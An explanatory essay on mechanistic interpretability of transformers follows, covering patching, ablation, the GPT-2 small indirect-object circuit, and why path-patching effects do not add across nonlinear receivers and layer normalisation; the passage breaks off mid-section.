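# Why computational graphs can mislead about causal mechanisms in transformers, and what path patching and related attribution methods assume about adding effects

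## What are computational graphs, circuits and patching?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most of it concerns transformers, which underlie nearly all current language models. Researchers typically pick one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, treat the model as a set of connected parts, and alter those parts to see which changes affect the output.

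### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a prompt through the model. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Between the tokens and the logits lies the residual stream. This is a vector, one for each token position, that starts as an embedding (numbers standing for the token and its place in the prompt) and grows by addition as it passes through the layers. A layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head assigns weights to the current position and those before it, takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds there, and adds a transformed version of the mix at the current position. A head "attends" to a position when it gives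 that position a large weight. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and puts the vector through a nonlinear function before adding its result. No component overwrites the stream, so at the end it is a plain sum:

final residual stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the components as reading from and writing to this shared channel, and most later work on circuits starts from that picture. The sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another. Each component computes its output from the stream at its layer, so a change to an early term also changes later ones. Layer normalisation also rescales the stream before the components read it and again before the final conversion to logits. The survey *Understanding AI from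 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of its equations because, for a fixed input, it is close to a linear step with a single rescaling factor.

### Graph, component and circuit

A computational graph is a drawing of the forward pass. Its nodes are operations, and its edges carry values from one operation to the next. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, take attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes, and define the input to a node as the sum of the outputs of every node with an edge to it. Because all components share the residual stream, each one has an edge to everything downstream of it. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has only 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its graph already has 32,491 edges. (That total counts a head's three inputs separately: the queries and keys, which set its attention weights,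 and the values, which supply the content it moves.)

Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph into components, the units they score or alter. A component is usually an attention head, an MLP layer or a learned feature, which is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept. It can also be an attention head at a single token position.

A circuit is a subgraph that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. Some definitions are stricter than others. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that behaves like the whole model on the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it operationally as any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

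The term "mechanism" is used even more loosely. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, point out that the literature on causality uses it for a causal chain from a cause to an effect, while interpretability researchers often use it without defining it this way. In the stricter sense that matters for patching, a mechanism is the way causes combine to produce a behaviour, which includes both the connections and the function that joins the causes.

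### The indirect object task

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject of the last clause and appears twice. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

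Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, and the difference was positive for 99.3% of the prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

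There are two reasons to prefer the logit difference to a probability. It cancels out components that merely raise the score of every name, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It is also close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so a component that adds a fixed vector to the stream shifts the logit difference by roughly a fixed amount. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can mislead, though, when a model strongly favours the wrong name, because almost any damage to the model then pushes the two logits closer together, which looks like an improvement.

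### Patching and ablation

Patching experiments need a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted version that removes or alters it. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names and call these prompts the ABC distribution. Another option is to swap the two names' roles, so that "John" becomes the right answer.

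These choices determine what an experiment can find, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda pair a prompt about the country that Angela Merkel leads with one about Joe Biden. Patching between the two will locate components that deal with the person, but it will miss any that establish that the answer should be a country, since both prompts ask for one.

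Activation patching then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but overwrite the chosen component's output with its saved value from the other prompt. Everything downstream recomputes as usual.

The third run can go in either direction. In noising, the prompt is clean and the component gets its corrupted value. In denoising, the prompt is corrupted and the component gets its clean value. Write Y for the output measure, usually the logit difference, and A for the component:

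noising effect of A = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with A corrupted)

denoising effect of A = Y(corrupted, with A clean) − Y(corrupted)

The noising effect is how much performance the model loses when we corrupt A, and the denoising effect is how much it regains when we restore only A. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. But when Judea Pearl introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, he defined it as the denoising effect, so the literature uses the same term for both.

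Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They stress that the two are not symmetric. Noising a component leaves the components before and alongside it at their clean values, whereas denoising leaves them at their corrupted values, so the two experiments test the same component in different contexts. A component's clean output also already incorporates information from earlier layers on the clean prompt, so restoring one late component can bring back the behaviour while the earlier components it depends on stay corrupted.

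Both versions change everything that A feeds into. A refinement called path patching changes only what travels along chosen routes through the graph.

Researchers sometimes want to remove a component altogether, which they call ablation or a knockout. They still have to replace its output with something, and three replacements are common.

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and suggested that later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant offset, in which case zero is an arbitrary and disruptive value.
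- **Mean ablation** substitutes the component's average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over the ABC prompts for that reason: every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would have preserved the very signal they wanted to remove.
- **Counterfactual-prompt ablation** uses the value from a single corrupted prompt, which makes it the same operation as noising. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, build their evaluations on it. Its attraction is that the component only ever takes a value that some real input would produce, which is not generally true of a mean or a zero.

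Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the metric and the corruption method in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and found that these choices could change the interpretation of patching results. They recommend corrupting a prompt by replacing tokens with similar ones, such as one name with another.

### The heads in the IOI circuit

Working backwards from the logits, mainly with path patching, Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Roughly in the order in which information flows:

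- **Previous-token heads** copy information about a token to the position after it, here from the first "John" to the next word.
- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John", attend to the first, and write its position into the stream.
- **Induction heads** produce the same signal by another route: from the second "John" they attend to the word after the first one, where the previous-token heads have left their information.
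- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it lowers the name movers' attention to "John".
- **Name movers** attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- **Negative name movers** also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the logit difference.
- **Backup name movers** normally do little of the copying, and take it over when a researcher knocks out the name movers.

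The circuit covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers while tracing it, although they found that the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) the average when only the circuit C is left intact. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as a gap:

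faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the full model's performance. Other papers prefer a ratio. Hanna and colleagues use

normalised faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones. A perfect circuit scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, and papers use the bare word "faithfulness" for both.

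Researchers also use the word "circuit" with two different aims, as the *MIB* benchmark paper observes. Some want to find the components that help the model perform the task, while others want every component with a sizeable effect, including harmful ones such as the negative name movers. A circuit that leaves out the harmful heads can outperform the full model, which meets the first aim but is an error under the second.

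Faithfulness cannot reveal whether a circuit has left something out. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and have half the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore added completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under further damage. For every set K of components in the circuit, the quantity

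incompleteness score = |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small, where "∖ K" means "with K knocked out as well". In the example, taking K to be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found leaves C with nothing, while M carries on with its twin.

Checking every K is out of the question, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and the scores stayed small. Then they searched greedily for sets that would make the score large, and found some that reached 3.09, most of the original logit difference. By its discoverers' own test, then, the best-known circuit in the field is incomplete. (Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for something else, namely how much of a behaviour the identified components account for.)

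### Why a 2019 model is still in use

GPT-2 small is much smaller than current models, and the *MIB* paper cautions that it may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger ones. Yet papers from 2026 still use IOI as a test case. Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider its circuit the closest thing to a ground truth in a realistic language model, because researchers worked it out by hand and knocked out whole groups of heads in the process. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives more practical reasons: the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with. Because people know roughly what a method should find on IOI, they can tell when it goes wrong there, but not how badly it would go wrong on a much larger model.

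A list of scores has to capture how the seven groups interact. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend, the negative name movers counteract the name movers, and the backups matter most when the name movers have been removed. A patching score usually comes from altering one component while the others keep their values from a single prompt, so effects measured separately may not always show how the parts work together.

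## Why does the computational graph not show how contributions combine?

An edge from one component to another means that the second reads the first one's output. Most components read many outputs at once, and the edges don't show how a component combines them. It might add them up, or it might respond only when two of them match. How it combines them is part of the mechanism, and determines what happens when two of those outputs change together.

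Formally, the graph includes the functions, since its nodes are operations. But a drawing of the graph shows only a label for each function, such as "head 9.6". *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) also leaves the functions out. It addresses what it calls localization, which is finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but not what those parts compute.

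The theory of causal models makes the gap precise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables plus one function per variable, which gives its value from the values of the others. The graph is not a separate ingredient, because it follows from the functions. There is an arrow from Y to X if

F_X(z, y) ≠ F_X(z, y′) for some z and some pair y, y′

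where F_X is the function for X and z is a setting of all the other variables. In words, there is at least one situation in which changing Y changes X. The arrow carries no information about how big the change is, or about how it depends on z. One can always derive the graph from the functions, but many different functions lead to the same graph, so there is no way back.

A computational graph shows which components feed into which, but not how each one combines its inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit with four binary inputs. Two XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal, each read one pair of inputs, and a third XNOR gate reads their outputs. Replacing one of the first two gates with an AND gate leaves every arrow in place but changes the circuit's output for some inputs.

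### One graph, three functions

Take two senders, A and B, that feed one receiver with output Y. Each sender has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The receiver computes one of these:

OR: Y = min(A + B, 1)

AND: Y = max(0, A + B − 1)

ADDER: Y = (A + B) / 2

The graph is the same in all three cases, with one edge from A and one from B. The outputs are also the same, 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The differences appear only under patching:

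| Intervention | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising effect of A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noising effect of B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noising effect of A and B together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising effect of A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Denoising effect of B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Denoising effect of A and B together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The names come from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, who added the ADDER to the AND and OR cases that Heimersheim and Nanda had discussed. (Their ADDER is the plain sum. Dividing by two just keeps the output between 0 and 1.)

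Effects add only in the ADDER case. In the OR case, each sender has a noising effect of 0, so a ranking by noising effect would put both at the bottom, although noising both removes the entire behaviour. In the AND case, the two noising effects add up to 2, twice the effect of noising both senders together. The interaction, meaning the joint effect minus the sum of the separate ones, is +1 for OR and −1 for AND under noising, and the signs swap under denoising.

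Chen and colleagues prove that, for gates wired directly to the output, noising each sender in turn finds all the inputs of an AND or ADDER gate but not those of an OR gate. Denoising each sender in turn finds all the inputs of an OR or ADDER gate but not those of an AND gate. They also report finding all three kinds of gate in GPT-2 small.

They say that any circuit is some combination of the three. This seems to need negative weights, since an XNOR receiver fits none of them alone:

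XNOR(A, B) = 1 − A − B + 2 × (A AND B)

If the receiver computes XNOR, noising either sender alone changes the output from 1 to 0, and noising both returns it to 1. The clean and corrupted prompts then give the same output, so a researcher comparing them would see no behaviour to explain.

### Where a transformer adds

Real components read vectors, not ones and zeros, but the test for additivity is the same. Let F be the receiver's function and u its input, and let two senders change that input by d₁ and d₂. Then

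interaction = F(u + d₁ + d₂) − F(u + d₁) − F(u + d₂) + F(u)

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly describes interactions between edges, using two edges that each add a fixed change to the same component's input. The changes add exactly because the residual stream is a sum, but whether their effects add depends on F. If F is a linear map plus a constant, the interaction is zero for any changes.

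So contributions add in the few places where a transformer is linear. Writing to the stream is linear, and so is the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, and so is the difference between two logits. An attention head is also linear in the values it moves, as long as its attention weights stay fixed.

Researchers use the second of these in direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into one share per component. The obstacle is the normalisation layer that sits between the stream and the unembedding. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that all of this can go into the neighbouring linear layers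 except the division, which is nonlinear. They compare two quantities for a component with output c:

direct effect = LN(r) · W − LN(r − c) · W

direct logit attribution = LN_cached(c) · W

Here r is the final residual stream, W is the unembedding and LN is the normalisation. LN_cached is the same normalisation with its divisor frozen at the value from the unmodified run. The direct effect is the change in the logits when c is deleted from the final stream and the outputs of later components are held fixed. Direct logit attribution approximates this effect. With the divisor frozen, the map from r to the logits is linear, so the components' shares add up to the logit, apart from constant terms.

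A two-dimensional example shows what freezing hides. Suppose two components write (3, 0) and (0, 4) to an empty stream, the normalisation divides by the vector's length, and the readout is the first coordinate.

1. The sum is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing gives (0.6, 0.8), so the readout is 0.6.
2. With the divisor frozen at 5, the first component gets 3/5 = 0.6 and the second gets 0/5 = 0. The shares add up to the readout.
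3. Now remove the second component. The stream is (3, 0), its length is 3, and the readout rises to 1.

The second component has an attribution of zero, yet removing it raises the readout by 0.4. It wrote nothing in the direction of the readout, but it made the vector longer and so shrank what the first component had written there. The removal effects do not add either. Removing the first component costs 0.6 and removing the second gains 0.4, which makes a net loss of 0.2, whereas removing both costs 0.6. (This takes the readout of an empty stream as 0. Real implementations avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant.)

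The attribution and the removal effect are both calculated correctly. The attribution divides up the number the model produced, while the removal effect compares that number with the one the model would have produced without the component. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which builds a whole linear graph of a transformer by treating the divisor as constant, states that its method measures contributions to the computation that occurred, not the effects of an intervention. Its interaction scores still predicted the effects of knocking components out. The systematic disagreement was in the first layer, where some components received high scores regardless of the prompt.

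How much the frozen divisor matters depends on a component's size relative to the rest of the stream. If the second component had written (0, 0.4), removing it would have moved the readout only from 0.99 to 1. In GPT-2 small, however, Baroni and colleagues found that direct logit attribution missed the direct effect by 49% of the effect's average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), measured over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. That figure is an average over all heads and ordinary text, so the error for the heads that matter most on a particular task could be smaller or larger. The error was exactly zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation.

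GPT-2 can be fine-tuned to work without normalisation, which is evidence about how much normalisation matters. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that the divisor varies little between inputs, except at the first token and end-of-text markers. Yet replacing it with a constant in every layer at once broke GPT-2 small so badly that fine-tuning could not repair it. Removing the normalisation layers one by one, with some fine-tuning after each, worked. The loss ended at 3.00, against 2.97 for a model fine-tuned the same way with its normalisation kept. Baroni and colleagues later did this for the whole GPT-2 family, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

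Heimersheim concludes that the usual practice of freezing the divisor "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". This seems right about what language modelling requires, but it is less clear for any particular unmodified model, because its weights were trained with normalisation and the model does not work without it. Baroni and colleagues were surprised to find that attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients, did not become significantly more accurate once normalisation was removed. Its accuracy should have improved if normalisation had been the main source of its error.

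### Where it does not add

The other nonlinear steps are in the attention heads and the MLP layers.

A head decides where to attend by computing a score for each position, which is the dot product of a query from the current position and a key from the other one. If one component adds dq to the query and another adds dk to the key, the score becomes

(q + dq) · (k + dk) = q·k + dq·k + q·dk + dq·dk

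The last term appears only when both components have made their change, so it behaves like an AND. The induction heads in the IOI circuit depend on a match of this kind between a query at the second "John" and a key that carries the previous-token heads' output, so corrupting either the query or the key breaks the match.

The head then turns its scores into attention weights with a softmax. Suppose that a name mover starts with equal scores for "Mary" and "John", and that two S-inhibition heads each lower the score for "John" by 2. Counting only the two names, the weight on "Mary" is 0.50 with neither S-inhibition head active, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. The two heads' effects on the score add exactly, but their effects on the weight do not. Noising one head lowers the weight by 0.10 and noising both lowers it by 0.48, so the pair affects attention like a softened OR, and each head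 looks minor while the other is active.

In an MLP layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its input and applies a nonlinear function. The simplest is ReLU(n) = max(0, n), and GPT-2 uses a smoothed relative of it. The AND receiver from the table is exactly one ReLU neuron:

AND: ReLU(A + B − 1)

The OR receiver takes two:

OR: ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1)

An ADDER is a neuron whose input never goes below zero. A single MLP layer could therefore be any of the three, with the same incoming edges, depending on its weights. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example of an AND, a neuron that promotes "Prize" after "Nobel Peace". It needs both the embedding of "Peace" and "Nobel" brought over by an earlier head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe something closer to an OR, with several correlated rules of thumb that feed a saturating function, such as a sigmoid. Once most of them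 agree, the rest make hardly any difference.

All this shows what MLP layers can do, but in practice they may do something simpler. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into small pieces and looked at how the pieces interact at MLP neurons. Their preliminary analysis, which they say is far from definitive, suggests that the interactions tend to be simpler than the worst case.

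The choice of metric can also create interactions. Suppose that two components each add 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", whatever the other does. In logits that is an ADDER. Measured as the probability of "Mary", again counting only the two names, it depends on where the difference starts:

| Logit difference with neither component | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
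| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

One component alone achieves most of what both do in the first row, as in an OR, but little of it in the second, as in an AND. Neither pattern reflects how the two components are connected.

This is a good reason to work in logits. Heimersheim and Nanda say that most patching effects are "linear and additive in logit space", with exceptions where a component's output depends on the logit difference it receives. The claim is strongest for what a component writes directly to the output. A patch to an early component also changes what every later head and MLP layer computes, and measuring the logit difference does not make those steps linear.

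### How little the graph rules out

In most uses of causal graphs, researchers make their strongest claims by leaving arrows out. A medical researcher who draws no arrow from a drug to a symptom is claiming that the drug does not directly affect the symptom, which could be wrong. A transformer's graph has hardly any missing arrows of this kind, because the shared stream links nearly every component to every later one. The missing arrows reflect the order of computation, since a head cannot affect an earlier layer, another head in its own layer or an earlier position in the text. These constraints are the same for every prompt and task, so they cannot help to explain a particular behaviour.

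An edge in such a graph is only a possible route. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of an attention layer that reads from different directions of the residual stream than an earlier layer writes to. The graph has an edge between the two layers, but it carries nothing useful. The earlier layer still affects the later one slightly, because whatever it writes changes the divisor in the normalisation. Baroni and colleagues point out that each component affects almost every later one in this way. Nearly all the edges are therefore real by the strict definition, which requires only that some change in the earlier component has some effect on the later one.

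The graph also depends on who draws it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and skip connections that add each layer's input to its output:

h(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(h(x)) + h(x)

If we split f₀ into two functions that sum to it and do the same with f₁, the new graph has more nodes and edges but computes the same output for every input. Researchers use other rewrites that also represent the same network correctly. They can divide an attention layer into heads, or a sequence into single tokens. They can also write an activation as its projection onto a subspace plus a remainder, or as its average plus its deviation from that average.

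Redrawing a computational graph can change the attribution scores even when the computation stays the same. Suppose a receiver computes min(2A, 1), where A is its only sender and has the value 1. Noising A to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so A looks essential. If we redraw A as two nodes that each carry half of its value, noising either one alone leaves the output at min(2 × 0.5, 1) = 1. Both nodes then score zero, and neither looks essential. With an additive receiver, each would have scored half of the total. The score for a whole attention layer may therefore differ from the sum of its heads' individual scores without either measurement being wrong.

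Redrawing the graph can even remove an edge. In the XNOR circuit, call the first two gates B₁ and B₂, and the output C. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second model with variables D₁ and D₂, where D₁ equals B₁, D₂ is already the final answer, and C copies D₂. The two models can be translated exactly into each other, since B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂). Yet flipping B₁ while holding B₂ fixed flips the output, while flipping D₁ with D₂ fixed does nothing. B₁ and D₁ always have the same value when the circuit runs normally, and whether that value has an effect depends on which other variable is held fixed. Patching also cannot always distinguish between graphs. In a toy network, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* found several sets of edges over the same nodes with identical scores under both noising and denoising.

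### The whole network as a causal model

One could reply that the network's functions are known, so we can keep them along with the graph. A network with all its functions is an exact causal model of itself. Mueller and colleagues treat the computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise treats a network plus a distribution of inputs as a structural causal model, the standard kind in causality research. To predict the effect of any intervention, one replaces the function at the chosen component with a constant and computes everything downstream. A patching experiment performs the same computation, so the prediction is always correct. The procedure works for any number of components and accounts for all interactions between them.

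The reply is correct. Geiger and colleagues remark that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. This makes interpretability unusual among the sciences, since nobody knows all such facts about a brain or an economy. But an explanation still has to be smaller than the network, because the facts come as millions or billions of numbers and, as Mueller and colleagues note, the full graph is too large to interpret directly.

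Being smaller does not have to mean losing the functions. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a complicated one. Let L be the network and H the simple model. One needs a map τ from the network's values to the simple model's values, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model, such that

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

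for every intervention i that ω covers. Intervening on the network and then summarising must give the same answer as summarising first and then intervening on the summary.

Geiger, Harding and Icard construct a neural network with 13 variables (four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and an output) and show that the XNOR circuit is an abstraction of it. In the circuit, B₁ corresponds to the first two hidden units of the first layer and has the value 1 when they are equal. B₂ corresponds to the other two. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit. One can test the claim by patching the first two hidden units with their values from a run on a different input, setting B₁ to match, and checking whether the network and the circuit agree. Because the circuit includes its gates, it also predicts what happens when one patches both pairs at once.

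Most published circuits and attribution graphs keep the nodes, the edges and a score for each, but leave out the functions. Bushnaq and colleagues say their own attribution graphs track how strongly one node influenced another but do not represent the functional relationship between them. They call their explanations incomplete because nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph without going back to the model.

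*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests treating an explanation as a stand-in for the network that should yield the same answers to a chosen set of causal questions. A list of noising effects is enough to find the effect of noising any one listed component on these prompts. Predicting the effect of noising two components together also requires a rule for combining the entries, and the usual rule is to add them. For the receivers in the table, adding predicts a joint effect of 1 for the ADDER, which is right, but 0 for the OR and 2 for the AND, where the true effect is 1 in both cases.

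## What does path patching measure, and where does it assume that paths add?

A component usually feeds many later components, and its noising effect covers all of those routes. If corrupting an S-inhibition head lowers the logit difference, the effect could come through the name movers or through another route. Path patching separates the routes by changing what a component sends along one of them and leaving the others alone. But each score still comes from a single change made while everything else stays clean, so the scores of two paths, like those of two components, need not add up to the effect of changing both.

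### One sender and one receiver

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. They choose a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either an input of a later head (its queries, keys or values) or the final residual stream. The method then takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
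2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again, with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. The MLP layers and normalisation recompute. Save what the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, with only the receiver set to the saved value. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual.

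The score is the change in logit difference between the first run and the last, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Because the other heads are frozen, the sender's change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. A "direct" path has no other head on it but may run through several MLP layers.

When the final residual stream was the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head), the name movers, lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, raised it. Wang and colleagues then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four S-inhibition heads, then searched for the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads' values. Because each round takes its receivers from the round before, a head that scores low never becomes a receiver, and nobody looks for the heads that feed it.

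Freezing leaves out any route through an intermediate head, including routes between heads of the same group. When there are several receivers, the method computes each one's new input separately, with the other heads held at their clean values, so an early name mover's influence on a later one is not counted. To measure the signals that the S-inhibition heads send, Wang and colleagues went back to ordinary activation patching, because the later name movers and negative name movers depend on the earlier ones too much to ignore.

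Path patching also omits the model's reaction to damage. When a researcher patches a name mover's direct path to the logits, the backup name movers keep their clean outputs. The score therefore measures the name mover's direct contribution, which may be much larger than what the model would lose without it. Wang and colleagues found the backups only when they knocked out all the name movers together and repeated the search.

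### A separate input for every path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from a sender and its receivers to any set of paths from input to output. The obstacle is that paths share nodes. In their two-layer network,

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

the layer f₀ feeds both f₁ and the output. To patch only the route through f₁, one would have to give f₀ two different values at the same time.

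Their solution is to "treeify" the graph. Wherever several nodes read the same value, they copy the whole part of the graph that produces it, so that each reader has a copy of its own. They continue until no node has more than one reader. The result is a tree with a separate copy of the input at the start of every path:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

- x₀ goes straight to the output.
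- x₁ goes through f₀ to the output.
- x₂ goes through f₁ to the output.
- x₃ goes through f₀ and then f₁.

The tree computes exactly what the network does when all four copies equal x, but each path carries its own input when the copies differ. The sender-and-receiver version with one receiver is a special case. It alters every path that goes through the sender and then the receiver without passing through another head between them.

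Treeifying is mainly a way of defining interventions, since a real model has far too many paths to list. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through any of 12 heads or skip attention, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes (13 × 2)¹², or about 95 quadrillion paths, even without separating token positions or a head's queries, keys and values. Researchers therefore make claims about large groups of paths, such as all those through a certain head, and the software computes repeated pieces only once.

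### Testing a set of paths

A hypothesis in this framework is the claim that a set of paths P is important on some distribution of inputs and that the remaining paths are not. To test it, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the paths in P the reference input x_r (the clean prompt) and all other paths the counterfactual input x_c (the corrupted one). Call the resulting output G_H(x_r, x_c). If the hypothesis holds, it should be the same as G(x_r). With δ as some measure of the difference between two outputs:

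average unexplained effect (AUE) = mean of δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))

average total effect (ATE) = mean of δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

The proportion a hypothesis explains is 100% if patching the supposedly unimportant paths never changes the output, and 0% if the hypothesis does no better than the claim that no path matters. It can also be negative, because a partly patched model's output can differ more from the original than a fully patched model's does.

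Like any patching experiment, the test covers only what differs between x_r and x_c. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show this with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 42-", which GPT-2 small completes with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowers that to 82.5%, but feeding the head a prompt with a different number leaves it at 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps recognise that the token is a number, which patching between two prompts that both contain a number cannot detect.

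All the unimportant paths get the same input x_c by design. Suppose that f₀(x) is roughly −x and the output is f₀(x) + x. Patching either path alone changes the output, but patching both with the same input changes almost nothing because the paths cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues want the pair to count as unimportant on this distribution, although neither path does by itself. Their method therefore tests a set of paths as a whole, and the result cannot be inferred from testing each path separately.

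### Four paths through two layers

The two-layer network has few enough paths that we can patch every combination of them. Let f₀(x) = x, with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0, and let f₁ be either min(z, 1) or max(0, z − 1), the OR and AND receivers from the previous section. In both cases, the output is 3 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual input. The table gives the drop in output when the listed paths get the counterfactual input.

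| Patched paths | f₁(z) = min(z, 1) | f₁(z) = max(0, z − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the four rows above | 2 | 4 |
| x₂ and x₃ together | 1 | 1 |
| All four together | 3 | 3 |

Although treeifying isolates each path perfectly, the single-path effects do not add up to the total effect, which is 3 in both networks. They sum to 2 in one network and 4 in the other.

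The whole discrepancy comes from x₂ and x₃, which meet inside f₁. x₁ and x₃ both run through f₀, but their effects add because, after treeifying, they join only in the final sum. In general, the effects of two paths add if the operation that joins them and every operation after it are linear. Few pairs of paths in a transformer satisfy this, because most meet in an attention head or an MLP layer, and all pass through the last normalisation.

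### Which uses need paths to add

Testing a stated set of paths doesn't assume that their effects add, because the experiment patches everything outside the set at once and measures the joint effect. In the min network, the experiment correctly gives 100% explained both for the hypothesis that x₀, x₁ and x₂ are enough and for the hypothesis that x₀, x₁ and x₃ are enough.

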